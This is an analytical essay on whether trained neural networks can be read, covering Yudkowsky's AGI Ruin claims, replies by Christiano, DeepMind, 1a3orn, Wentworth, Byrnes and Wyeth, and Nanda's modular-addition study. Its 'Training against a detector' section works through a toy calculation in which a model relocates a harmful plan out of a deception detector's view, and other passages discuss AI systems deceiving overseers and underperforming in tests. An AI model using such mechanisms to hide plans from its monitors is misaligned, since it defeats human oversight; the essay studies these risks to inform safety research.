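All four DeepMind comments on this item were "mostly agree", and nearly all of them went on to qualify it.

The prediction that other developers would carry on is open to doubt. One respondent thought that clear evidence of an existing prototype trying to kill people would massively change the situation by transforming the debate among researchers, laboratories and the wider world. Another pointed out that interpretability helps with cooperation. But the evidence would have to persuade a rival who has invested billions, and a finding that only one laboratory's specialists could follow might not. Christiano saw a good chance that the world would respond to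 the danger in a totally unproductive way, but he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would react if a company tried to take control.

Yudkowsky needs the claim that only a stronger AI could stop the others because he thinks somebody must carry out a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate how much power a real pivotal act would take. Christiano thought the whole idea was misguided. He expected AI systems that were not yet catastrophically dangerous to speed up alignment research and demonstrate the risk convincingly, which he thought could greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive act. The DeepMind team also disagreed with the idea of a pivotal act more than with almost anything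 else on the list.

The remaining claim is that knowing about a plan does not help anyone build a model without one. Yudkowsky says only that the knowledge does not "thereby" let us build a safe system, which is hard to deny but weak. His conclusion requires the stronger claim that being able to read models would be of little help in building safe ones, and this is much less obvious. Developers who can read models could train ten of them in ten different ways, see which ones contain plans to deceive, and study what the others have in common. One DeepMind respondent described a major hope of this kind, in which researchers use interpretability to supervise training and so never end up with the medium-strength system that wants to kill them.

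### Training against a detector

Yudkowsky's answer to that hope is item 27. It concerns what happens when developers use their ability to read models as part of the training:

1. A detector recognises some forms that a bad thought can take inside a model, but not all of them.
2. Developers train the model to make the detector report fewer bad thoughts.
3. A model can achieve this by having fewer bad thoughts, or by having them in a form that the detector does not recognise.
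4. Therefore the training pushes partly towards better thoughts and partly towards hidden ones, and the more it does the latter, the less the detector is worth.

MIRI in 2016 and Olah in 2019 had already raised similar worries.

A toy calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose that a model can hold a harmful plan in two places, with strengths x and y, neither of which can be negative. The detector sees only x. Suppose also that the plan helps the model with its task, and helps most when x + y = 1. Training then reduces this error:

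(x + y − 1)² + x

The squared part measures how badly the model does its task, and the extra x is the penalty from the detector. At the start the whole plan is in the visible place, so x = 1 and y = 0. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 lowers x to 0.9 and leaves y at 0. The plan is now too weak for the task, so the next step raises y to 0.02 while lowering x to 0.82. If training goes on, x falls to 0 and y rises to 1, so the detector's reading drops to 0 while the plan is as strong as it was at the start.

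Now suppose the plan is useless for the task, so the error is (x + y)² + x. Training reduces x to 0 while y stays at 0. The plan is gone, so the same detector has worked as its makers intended.

The danger in item 27 therefore depends a good deal on whether the rest of the training rewards the bad thought. Yudkowsky expects that it will because he thinks gaining resources, avoiding interference and appearing friendly are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system trained on difficult tasks would tend to find its way back to them. If a detector covered both places, the plan could not escape detection, but in the first example a penalty of this size would reduce it only by half. Doubling the penalty would remove it, and the model would then do worse at its task.

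Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the detector out of training and using it only for a final check. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a plotting model, and that the detector catches nine out of ten of these and never flags an honest one. If the developers throw away every model that fails, one in eleven of those that pass will be plotting, instead of one in two. That is still far from safe, but it is an improvement, and it does not teach any model to hide. The problem returns if the developers respond to each failure by adjusting the training until a model passes, because then they are optimising against the detector themselves, only more slowly. Christiano used item 27's subject, training with interpretability tools, as his example of Yudkowsky treating an objection to one way of carrying out a project as an objection to the project itself.

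One DeepMind respondent agreed with item 27 and called it an important point to be careful about. Another mostly agreed but found the wording misleading, since it suggests that the result will be a deceptive model when nobody knows whether it will be deceptive or aligned. A third was not sure how much of a problem this would be in practice. The team listed an empirical study of this question among the possible implications for its own work, and researchers ran related experiments in 2025 and 2026.

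### Problems that a readable AI would share

Yudkowsky stops talking about matrices in items 28 to 32, and most of what he says there would apply to any system smarter than the people inspecting it, even one built entirely from parts its makers understood.

In item 28, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot check all the possibilities a smarter AI examines. Similarly, someone who understands every line of a minimax chess program still cannot say what it will play in a complicated position, because it examines millions of positions and a person can examine a few dozen. In item 29, he adds that an AI's outputs pass through the real world, which people only partly understand, before they have their final effects. A biologist could read every letter of a DNA sequence that an AI had designed and still not know what the resulting protein would do inside a human body.

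Reading the system would still help with these problems. Somebody who reads the chess program learns that its goal is to win, and can predict that it probably will, without foreseeing any of its moves. One DeepMind respondent similarly suggested, in response to item 29, that people might be able to judge an AI's proposals by its reasoning when they cannot evaluate the consequences directly.

Item 30 is the one that both replies rejected. Yudkowsky argues that an AI strong enough to carry out a pivotal act must know things that people do not, so people will not be able to work out everything its plan would do. Christiano answered that in almost every area of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it, and that this would also apply to contributions to alignment research. One of the two DeepMind comments gave the same reason for disagreeing, and the other rejected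 the idea of a pivotal act.

Christiano's point is true of some problems. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes longer than multiplying 83 by 97 to check them. But most of the research people have checked came from colleagues who were not trying to deceive them. Yudkowsky says in the same item that nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan devised by an unaligned human who was as smart as they were and trying to fool them. Whether item 30 holds seems to depend on which outputs people would need. It is safe to accept a mathematical proof from an enemy if one can check each step, but not a long computer program or a new organism.

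Item 31 is in effect an argument for interpretability. A system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, even about how clever it is, so nobody can rely on behaviour alone. The natural response is to look inside the system, as one DeepMind respondent who agreed with the item said. The item is a reason for despair only if looking inside does not work, which is the subject of item 25.

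In item 32, Yudkowsky writes that words are only a trace of human thought, most of which happens below the surface and never gets into any dataset. He concludes that training a powerful system entirely on human words is hard and probably impossible, unless the system develops an inner intelligence that works out what people would say. This matters for readability because an AI that thought the way people write would be much easier to follow. Christiano found the claim fairly plausible but not at all obvious. He thought five years of progress in language models had made it about as likely as not that AI trained to imitate human thought would be economically competitive when AI became powerful enough to transform the world. He added that many techniques lie between copying people's individual steps of reasoning and training only on results.

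### Alien contents

In item 33, Yudkowsky gives two reasons why nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking. The matrices are opaque, and their contents are "very likely, incredibly alien", so they would not translate well into comprehensible human thinking even if we could see past the numbers.

He leaves it unclear how strong this claim is. If "would not translate well" means that no amount of study would ever help, item 33 is the in-principle claim, and it contradicts his own introduction. If it means only that translation would be slow and difficult, it is another reason to doubt that researchers will finish in time. People have learned to use concepts that first seemed very strange, such as those of quantum mechanics, but it took many physicists decades. He may also have meant different things for GPT-3 and for a superintelligence. The item opens with "the AI" in general, but its only example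 is GPT-3, which was worse than people at most things.

Even with excellent tools, a researcher may not understand a system whose concepts are alien. They could isolate a feature perfectly and see exactly when it becomes active, and still have no word for what it stands for. Olah had guessed that this would begin only above roughly human level, but Yudkowsky put it much earlier, at GPT-3.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was "wildly overconfident" here too. He found it plausible that AI systems would learn much of how to think by predicting what people say, because prediction gives them such quick feedback, even if language captures human thought only shallowly. They might also build up most of their scientific knowledge through an explicit process that people would recognise as science. And since AI systems are fast and cheap, he expected them to transform the world well before they needed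 a superhuman understanding of it. If so, the first systems to transform the world could be strange in some ways and still fairly understandable.

The DeepMind team was split on item 33. One respondent agreed with it for highly intelligent AI, and one thought it depended on the details of the system. A third said that researchers knew too little about how neural networks work, and that what they did know was ambiguous. The one who disagreed cited the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different minds studying the same world tend to arrive at many of the same concepts because the world makes some ways of summarising it much more useful than others. For example, a person, a dog and a neural network may all treat a tree as one object because doing so is useful.

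In the comments below the post, a team member gave their own view. They expected AI to have many alien concepts in areas where it far surpasses people, such as AlphaFold's predictions of how proteins fold. They expected that much of GPT-3's internal processing could be put into terms people understand, since people are very good at language and GPT-3 was better only in some respects. They thought this mattered for safety because even a system with many alien concepts might have a familiar one for "am I deceiving the humans", and researchers could hope to find it without translating all the rest.

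This would be enough to answer the question in item 25, which does not require a full translation of the model's mind. But in 2022, nobody could show whether such a concept existed in a language model. Experiments on the contents of language models came later.

While collecting its answers, the DeepMind team found that people often agreed with an item as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and a single rating could not show both. This fits items 25 to 27 especially well, where nearly everyone accepted the statements but hardly anyone drew his conclusion. In its early 2023 strategy outline, the team described interpretability as possible but probably very hard. It expected some trade-off between making systems powerful and keeping them understandable, but did not think this was a fundamental obstacle.

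## 2023: the TIME op-ed and the dispute over easier alternatives

Most readers of the AGI Ruin list already followed AI safety. Less than a year later, Yudkowsky put the same complaint to a general audience in an op-ed that TIME published on 29 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. An open letter published that day asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought a pause was better than nothing but declined to sign because the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

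### What Yudkowsky claimed in TIME

Yudkowsky wrote that people could, in principle, survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but only with very careful preparation and new scientific discoveries. He thought survival would probably also require "not having AI systems composed of giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". This is the comparative claim that people's chances depend partly on what an AI is made of, and that arrays of trained numbers are a bad choice.

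He does not say what would be better, or that anything better exists. If every possible superhuman AI had to consist of such arrays, his sentence could still be true, and the lesson would be that nobody should build one, which he argues anyway. So showing that there is no readable alternative would not refute his case for a halt. It would only remove the hope, which MIRI had pursued in its 2018 programme, of reaching the same kind of machine by a safer route.

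Yudkowsky returns to the arrays in an aside about consciousness, saying that we have no idea how to decode anything that goes on in them and therefore cannot determine whether an AI is aware of itself. He thinks GPT-4 is probably just imitating talk of self-awareness from its training data, but adds that nobody knows. He makes the current-tools claim as sweepingly here as he did in the AGI Ruin list.

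He also argues that AI may not be made safe in time. It took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the abilities of 2023. In his view, making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing literally everyone, could easily take half as long, or thirty years. Meanwhile, the power of AI systems was growing far faster than anyone's understanding of what happens inside them.

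If he could write the laws himself, he might exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that they did not learn from internet text and that training stopped before they began to talk or plan. He would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. The conditions limit what the AI learns and how far its training goes, but do not require it to be built from anything other than arrays of numbers.

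### The phrase in his talks and interviews

Yudkowsky used the phrase freely in 2023, sometimes as little more than a name for a language model. In an interview early that year, transcribed in Bankless' *Full Transcript*, the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast asked him how worried people should be about ChatGPT. He answered "Zero", saying it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong, and they asked how he knew.

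He gave two reasons. First, people kept finding better ways to prompt the model, but each one improved it only a little, and taking over the world would require a very large jump. Second, the model failed to predict some things a person would say next. Training had pushed it very hard to predict text, so if it had the missing ability somewhere in the "giant inscrutable matrices", it would have been using it.

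This conclusion about what the matrices contain was reached without reading them. It is reasonable for any ability that helps to predict text. It would be much weaker for a model that had learned to do badly on purpose in tests, and it reveals little about a model's goals.

His TED talk that year was harsher. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. He described them as matrices of floating-point numbers that people nudge towards better performance until they "inexplicably start working". This combines ignorance of what a particular trained network has learned with ignorance of why training works so well in general. A complete theory of training might still leave people unable to read GPT-4.

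Rob Bensinger of MIRI set out the case more systematically in April 2023 in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He discusses opacity mainly in the last two of his ten points. Point 9 is that current machine learning is very opaque and mostly lets developers adjust stand-ins for what they want in a system's behaviour, instead of designing those features directly. Point 10 lists things that a civilisation ready for smarter-than-human AI should be able to do. If an AI is developing nanotechnology, for example, its developers should be able to inspect it and confirm that it is thinking only about a particular room, that it represents the goal they intended, that it plans only so far ahead, and that it cannot think about humans at all.

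Bensinger saw no obvious way to do such things with opaque deep networks, even with unlimited time to work on any relatively concrete research direction. But he did not make the in-principle claim. He said unlimited time would be enough if the instruction were to think about the problem until somebody solved it, since there are presumably ways forward that nobody knows yet.

He also explains why he does not see opacity as the root of the danger. He thinks that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some hugely ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, because most such plans involve gathering resources and removing threats. He expects current methods to produce systems whose plans are closer to these random ones than to those of a civilisation of brilliant humans. A readable system that produced the same plan would be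 just as dangerous to run, though its makers would have a better chance of noticing the danger.

Yudkowsky in the op-ed and Bensinger in his list both claim that deep learning is a bad way to build an AI, perhaps too bad for humanity to survive, but neither calls it the worst possible way.

That spring, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

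People on LessWrong disagreed about how much this mattered. One reader argued that saying other kinds of AI would be safer is not much use if none of them ever had a chance of working. Another replied that Yudkowsky had doubted only that this particular wave of neural networks would reach AGI, and had always thought that some such network might eventually work and would be unsafe.

The admission is about what networks can do, and a person can underestimate their abilities and still be right that they are hard to read. But it counts against his judgement of which methods are promising, and anyone looking for a replacement for gradient descent relies on that kind of judgement.

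### Does general intelligence have to be connectionist?

About a week after the op-ed, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the essay against the phrase. 1a3orn mainly criticized the advice that often came with the phrase, which was to look for a kind of AI that is easier to read.

1a3orn begins the essay by imagining a universe in which only connectionist systems, those made of huge numbers of simple, uniform, connected units, can have general intelligence, and argues that it would look exactly like ours. Animals there would become clever by adding more units. The cleverest species might grow heads so large that childbirth became dangerous, while flying animals, which cannot carry the weight, would pack smaller neurons more tightly. Once the cleverest species had computers, it might spend decades writing specialised programs to recognise images, transcribe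 speech and translate languages, and then connectionist software would overtake all of them within a few years.

1a3orn says this is not proof, and that a future Newton of intelligence might confirm or refute it. But 1a3orn argues that anyone who still expects a non-connectionist route should say what they predict that 1a3orn does not.

Several readers doubted that evolution is strong evidence. It works by small changes, so it tends to find designs that can be improved gradually without being understood. One reader compared this with movement, where animals have legs but vehicles do better on most terrain with wheels or tracks. Another noted that an ordinary computer already consists of billions of simple, uniform transistors. Perhaps any general-purpose machine needs many such units, and the program running on it can still be as orderly as people care to make it.

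The more interesting objection was that 1a3orn's hopes for interpretability undermine the rest of the essay. Interpreting a network means finding a higher-level description of what it does. If such a description exists, then in principle somebody could have written it directly, as programmers wrote the rule-based AI of earlier decades. So it makes sense to wish the field had taken that route.

1a3orn replied that being able to convert a network into another form does not mean that anyone could have found the other form first. It appears that any ReLU network can be converted into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that computes exactly the same function. The XOR network from the first section shows how. Let s = x + y:

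1. Is s at most 0? If so, the output is 0.
2. If not, is s at most 1? If so, the output is s.
3. If not, the output is 2 − s.

Each ReLU unit is either off or on, and the tree needs a separate branch for each combination that can occur. Two units have at most four combinations, and this network uses three of them. A hundred units have up to 2^100, which is more than 10^30. A tree equivalent to the network exists, but nobody could train one that large with the usual methods for decision trees.

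The critic answered that the right description of a network is the algorithm that training actually found, not just any equivalent one. On this view, gradient descent produces a program, awkwardly expressed as weights, and interpretability recovers that program. Since gradient descent finds it blindly with limited computing, people who understood the subject should be able to find it in fewer steps.

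But gradient descent finds the program in its unreadable form with relatively little compute, because it can follow a slope for each weight. Ordinary source code has no such slopes, so searching through readable programs might take far more compute. The only sure way to get the readable version may be to train the network and then interpret it.

Chess is a better example for the critics. For decades, chess programs played well using hand-written rules for judging positions, which neural networks later replaced. One reader took this as evidence that the hand-written approach could have kept improving, only more slowly. That is hard to test because it is a prediction about a world in which people had abandoned neural networks. Chess is also a narrow domain with fixed rules, and the same approach did much worse on language.

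1a3orn then argued that the known connectionist alternatives to matrices are harder to read. Neurons in a brain fire at their own times, and a system whose parts work out of step is almost always harder to follow than one that runs in order. Someone could also build artificial neurons as physical devices, but then even measuring the strength of one connection might be a huge undertaking. With matrices, a researcher can copy every number and repeat any calculation. 1a3orn concluded that, of the known ways to build general intelligence, matrix operations in fixed order are by far the easiest to understand, but allowed that people could still make them easier.

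This comparison is probably right, but it covers only a few designs. A reader who had spent years studying the brain agreed that its individual connections are much harder to read than weights, but found the brain as a whole easier to understand because its regions have fairly fixed jobs. The long-distance wiring is in place before birth, and afterwards neurons can mostly change only their local connections. He described a neuron as a house in San Diego whose output fibre ends in Manhattan. The fibre can move a few buildings in either direction, but it cannot move to Washington. This limit is why everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head. In a transformer, training can put a given function in almost any layer or spread it over several.

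He wanted engineers to keep using big matrices but connect them in fixed ways, with deliberate bottlenecks between the parts. 1a3orn supported this and expected it to make systems easier to read, but thought there were limits because cleverer animals seemed to have more all-purpose brain tissue. The other reader disagreed, since humans had expanded particular regions, especially the prefrontal cortex. A third person pointed out that the connections in an artificial network are fixed too, and that changing only their strength is enough to make it do very different things. Fixed wiring therefore does not guarantee that each part keeps one job.

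By this stage the dispute was mostly about how to divide the matrices up, and whether a divided system would still be as capable.

### The matrices or the world?

1a3orn next argued that most of the difficulty of reading a network comes from what it learned about. A network trained on images learns to detect lines, then curves, then eyes and faces, and researchers already understood some of this. Language can describe anything that exists, could exist or could not exist. A model that predicts it well must therefore represent a great deal of the world, and will be hard to read whatever form it takes.

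In the essay, 1a3orn asked whether any other kind of model that had learned from all human text and predicted it as well as GPT-4 would be simpler. 1a3orn measured prediction by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten options. 1a3orn predicted, with high confidence, that any machine-learning model that matched transformers on this measure would be very hard to interpret at first.

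One reader replied that there are so many possible models that a simpler one with the same score almost certainly exists. This is surely true, but it does not explain how to find that model. Another reader imagined what it might look like: a hand-written version of ChatGPT in which a chess engine answers questions about chess, an algebra program does algebra, and a long list holds the facts. Changing the entry "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" would add penguins to the program's poems about Canada and remove them from its poems about Antarctica. Such a program would be enormous and take far too long to write by hand, so the reader asked whether an algorithm could write it.

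Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with 1a3orn's main thesis that substantially easier alternatives probably don't exist, and thought that anything inherently interpretable in the conventional sense was doomed. But he objected to the suggestion that networks are hard to interpret because of the domain and not their structure. He called networks "weird and cursed", saying that they store features in superposition, that their representations are confused, and that explanations that seem clean are often illusions. 1a3orn accepted this and said the essay had made interpretability work sound too easy.

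One of the researchers whose successes 1a3orn had cited also asked for a correction. By changing a single activation, they could steer a maze-running network to only about half of the locations in many mazes, not to any location they chose.

Arithmetic shows why Nanda had a point. The domain is simple, since the school method for long multiplication fits on a page. Yet Yudkowsky told Bankless that ChatGPT was still not very good at long multiplication without the right instructions. Its internal method was less reliable than the school method, and probably messier. The difficulty here comes from how the network learned and stored the skill.

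So the domain seems to set a minimum difficulty, because no faithful account of a system that knows as much as GPT-4 can be short, just as no good encyclopaedia can be. Trained networks are harder to read than that, and how much harder is an empirical question that nobody in this exchange could answer. The comparative claim depends on the answer, because a different method could remove only the difficulty that doesn't come from the domain.

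1a3orn's last argument was about the word "inscrutable", and it held that mystery is in the observer and everything can be understood. 1a3orn gave the example of an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, talks about the "giant inscrutable movements" of the stars, and advises his students to try something else. He would be leading them away from the tables Kepler used to find his laws.

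This is right as a point about language, and it counts against the in-principle claim. It does little to weaken the in-time claim, since something we could understand in fifty years is still inscrutable now in the way that matters. One reader also found the comparison misleading because people can choose how to build an AI but not how the planets move. And Tycho's tables were measurements of planetary motion, which turned out to obey simple laws, while a network's weights are themselves the object being studied and may not follow any simple law.

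### What labels hide

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth had already disputed the claim that the supposedly readable kind of AI was easier to interpret. He used the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl as his example. In a well-known one, the season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

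The diagram looks easy to read, but Wentworth argued that the labels do most of the work and the mathematics ignores them. His point is easy to check by writing the model out. Suppose each variable has just two values, so that the season, for example, is either summer or not. The model then needs one probability for every combination of values that a variable's causes can take:

| Variable | Caused by | Probabilities needed | One set of labels | Another set |
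|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | nothing | 1 | season | season |
| V2 | V1 | 2 | sprinkler | room temperature |
| V3 | V1 | 2 | rain | exercise |
| V4 | V2 and V3 | 4 | wet pavement | quality of sleep |
| V5 | V4 | 2 | slippery pavement | next day's productivity |

The computer stores eleven probabilities and the arrows between the variables. Both sets of labels fit the same structure, and the program would run the same way if the labels were random strings. Wentworth sees interpretability as working out what the internal parts correspond to in the world. Someone who finds a variable called "tree" has to check that it tracks trees, as they would with a neuron. He even suggested that we are lucky deep learning is winning, since its unlabelled parts at least make our ignorance obvious.

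Wentworth is right that a name is not evidence of what a variable represents, but his argument is weaker for the many causal models in which each variable is something people measure. In such a model, "rain" means rain because the numbers came from a rain gauge. The problem arises with variables that the system invents for itself, and a system with wide knowledge of the world would need a vast number of them.

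Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Wentworth's point was important but that his title was too strong. If a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled numbers to solve with deep learning and 5 with a probabilistic program, the program is obviously easier to read. If it takes a quadrillion with deep learning and a trillion with the program, the program may still be easier to read in some literal sense, but nobody can read either. Byrnes would have preferred a title to the effect that logic and probability systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. He expected them to become that if people scaled them up to AGI, because they would then contain billions of unlabelled parts inferred from data.

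Supporters of symbolic models answer that some very large models of the world are readable, even though no single person understands all of them. The Unity game engine models how objects move and collide, Pixar's RenderMan models light, and the GLEAMviz simulator models how epidemics spread. Teams wrote them in pieces that other people can read.

These are better examples than the sprinkler because they are both large and useful. But each covers one subject that people already understood well enough to write down, and none of them learned its contents. It is an open question whether a program could write such models itself, about everything, and keep them as tidy as the ones people write.

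### What was the alternative supposed to be?

In August 2025, Byrnes put the question directly to Yudkowsky's supporters in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* He was puzzled by a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky was dismissive about mortal humans making billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers secure against jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse.

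Byrnes asked whether the source code of the better kind of AI would contain facts like "tires are usually black". If so, he argued, the code would be too long and complicated for anyone to read, because there are many kinds of tires, some are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. He cited Cyc, a decades-long project to hand-code common-sense knowledge, as a warning. If not, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was also short and clear, and the resulting model is still hard to read.

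Byrnes then considered what Yudkowsky might have meant. If the problem was the matrices, he asked, would people feel better about a diagram with 175 billion arrows, in which one anonymous node connects to another with strength 0.034? If the problem was the number of parameters, would 175,000 be few enough? An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so that would leave fewer than nine numbers for each word and everything associated with it. Perhaps Yudkowsky thought that any AGI would contain billions of inscrutable numbers and that this was why people should stop. But Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky considered the numbers a bad decision rather than unavoidable. He also allowed that it might have been an off-the-cuff tweet.

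The replies contained three defences of the idea that people could have built something better.

One commenter offered a rule of thumb from engineering that people who want a complex thing to be secure limit the methods they use to make it, rather than making it in any old way and trying to secure it afterwards. Someone who writes a program in a suitable formal language can often prove fairly easily that it is secure, while someone who downloads an unknown program may struggle to prove anything important about it.

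Whether a program ever stops is a simple example. If a programming language allows only loops whose length is fixed before they start, every program in it stops, and nobody has to check each one. With unrestricted loops, nobody can tell whether some programs will stop. The commenter's example was the Collatz conjecture. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 7, the sequence reaches 1 after 16 steps. Every number tried so far reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all numbers do, so a program that depended on this would be very hard to certify. The remedy is to use methods that never produce such a program.

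Other people called the example sloppy. Mathematicians have proved a lot about the Collatz process, and the conjecture holds for every starting number up to 2^71, which covers any number a program can store in 64 bits. Byrnes agreed about the wording but thought the main point was sound. It is easy to keep a hidden backdoor out of one's own code but hard to rule one out in a program from the internet.

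This is the best defence of the comparative claim, and it fits the tweet, which was about security. It also makes readability less important, because a builder who restricts the method gets a guarantee about the result without reading it, much as the interval arithmetic that Soares admired in 2018 guarantees how large an error can be. But nobody in the discussion named a restriction that would rule out plotting and still allow general intelligence. Unlike "always stops", "never deceives its makers" does not yet have an exact definition.

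Several people thought Yudkowsky had wanted people to understand the machinery that forms beliefs and chooses actions, but had never wanted the facts themselves to be readable. In such a system, one module would turn sensory data into beliefs in a known format, a known rule would update them, and another known rule would choose actions and score them against a stated goal. The system could contain a billion concepts, but its designers would know what a concept was and what the system did with it.

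This answers Byrnes's dilemma, because GPT-3 does not work that way. Its designers understand the rule that adjusts the weights, but the trained model learned the rules by which it reasons. One commenter listed the assumptions behind the older hope: that a system's way of deciding is separate from its picture of the world, that it is much shorter than that picture, and that it gets closer to a simple ideal theory as the system improves. The commenter thought large language models had violated all three assumptions. That seems right about the separation, since nobody designed these models with separate parts for knowing and deciding. The commenter could not establish whether researchers might still find a compact decision procedure inside one.

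**Readable goals might be enough.** The third defence was that an unreadable picture of the world would be acceptable if people were confident about the system's goals. A superintelligence would understand many things that people do not, so its beliefs would never be fully readable, but its goals could be simple. In Yudkowsky's early plan, as one commenter described it, a small team would write human values into the first version and prove that the system would keep them while it rewrote itself. Later versions could then be completely inscrutable. The commenter thought this plan was wildly over-optimistic even at the time.

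Other commenters raised two problems. The first is that an AI with a harmless goal can still do terrible things if it has strange beliefs. If it came to believe that it lived in a simulation whose operators would reward some bizarre act with whatever it wanted, it would perform the act. The second is that goals have to refer to something. To make an AI care about humans, its makers have to find the part of its picture of the world that represents humans and check that it matches what they mean by the word. If it is slightly off, a powerful system may exploit the difference. So the makers still need to read at least some of the network's contents, though far less than all of them.

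One exchange in the same discussion returned to the argument of the TIME op-ed. A commenter argued that inscrutability was inevitable because intelligence takes in many numbers, weighs many pieces of evidence and outputs probabilities, and anything that does this well will look much like a giant matrix. The commenter added that logic-based systems had fallen behind in the 1990s and would never catch up. Someone replied that if linear algebra would probably kill everyone and logic probably would not, people could agree to use logic even though it works worse. The first commenter favoured a permanent worldwide halt, a position that did not depend on logic-based systems working.

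### Short algorithms that grow unreadable

All of these defences assume that starting with clear machinery would help later. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners, questioned this in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), a few months before Byrnes did. He examined the dream of a short, beautiful program for intelligence, with careful comments explaining each choice. He described his essay as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

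Wyeth thought that such a program was possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He had several reasons. Deep learning already behaves this way, since the procedures for training and running a transformer are not very complicated, while the trained model is. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program which can learn to predict sequences up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. For some computing problems, every program has a much faster alternative, and Wyeth took this as a sign that the best methods for a task may be endlessly complicated. A commenter pointed out that the faster programs rely on tables of facts that nobody can compute, so this result probably has little bearing on real machines.

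His remaining reason was about compression. The instruction "write ab 500,000 times" can replace a million characters of "abababab" because it exploits the repetition. A description with no patterns left to exploit can't be shortened further, and it looks random to an outsider. To the extent that understanding something means compressing it, a mind with very deep knowledge would look like noise from the outside.

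This describes an ideal limit, and present networks are far from it. Part of what a network's weights record is arbitrary, as the rescaled XOR network in the first section showed. Some of the complexity in today's models is therefore unnecessary, and a better method might remove it. Wyeth's argument is about the complexity that would remain.

Wyeth argued that a short program gives its makers little protection once it has turned itself into something unreadable, and that it may not even make clear what the system is trying to achieve. In one sense a transformer has a clear aim during its main training, which is to assign high probability to the next token, but the trained model may pursue something else. Wyeth suspected that the simplest programs for intelligence would have the same problem. He still expected a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to somewhat more elegant and much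 safer algorithms, mainly because people could then choose the system's goal wisely.

One of his readers thought that a well-understood design could at least rule out particular failures. For example, an AI with the right limits on its probabilities would not give everything it has to a stranger who promises an astronomically large reward. But the reader added that safety means ruling out every failure, and that understanding a system well often just means knowing how it will kill you.

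## 2022 to 2024: what researchers could read inside networks

The most direct test of the claim that neural networks cannot be read even in principle is to try to read a trained one. Olah's team had already done this for parts of image networks, and between 2022 and 2024 researchers tried it on transformers. They started with a network small enough to explain almost completely, then moved to commercial language models, where they found many meaningful parts but could not say what they had missed.

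### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock, so 100 plus 50 is 150 minus 113, or 37. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, each with its answer, without giving it this rule, and kept the other pairs for testing.

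The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

The sizes of the network's layers imply that it has about 227,000 weights. Nanda worked out what they compute:

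1. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits k × a/113 of a full turn round the circle, and the network stores that position as the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. It adds the two angles, using the school identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives each possible answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). This is largest, at 1, when C is the same point on the circle as A + B.
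4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14. The number 100 goes round the circle 1,400/113 times, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another, or 140.2 degrees. The number 50 makes 6 full turns and 22/113 of another, or 70.1 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. The identities then give:

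- cosine of the sum = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864
- sine of the sum = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 66/113 of a turn. The number 37 is at exactly that point, because 14 × 37 is 518, and 518/113 of a turn is four full turns plus 66/113 of another. Its score is therefore 1.

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total for all five frequencies |
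|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

For simplicity, the totals give each frequency equal weight. With frequency 14 alone, 45 would score almost as high as 37, because the eight steps between them, each 14/113 of a turn, add up to 112/113 of a turn. The other frequencies separate the two answers, and only 37 scores 1 at all five.

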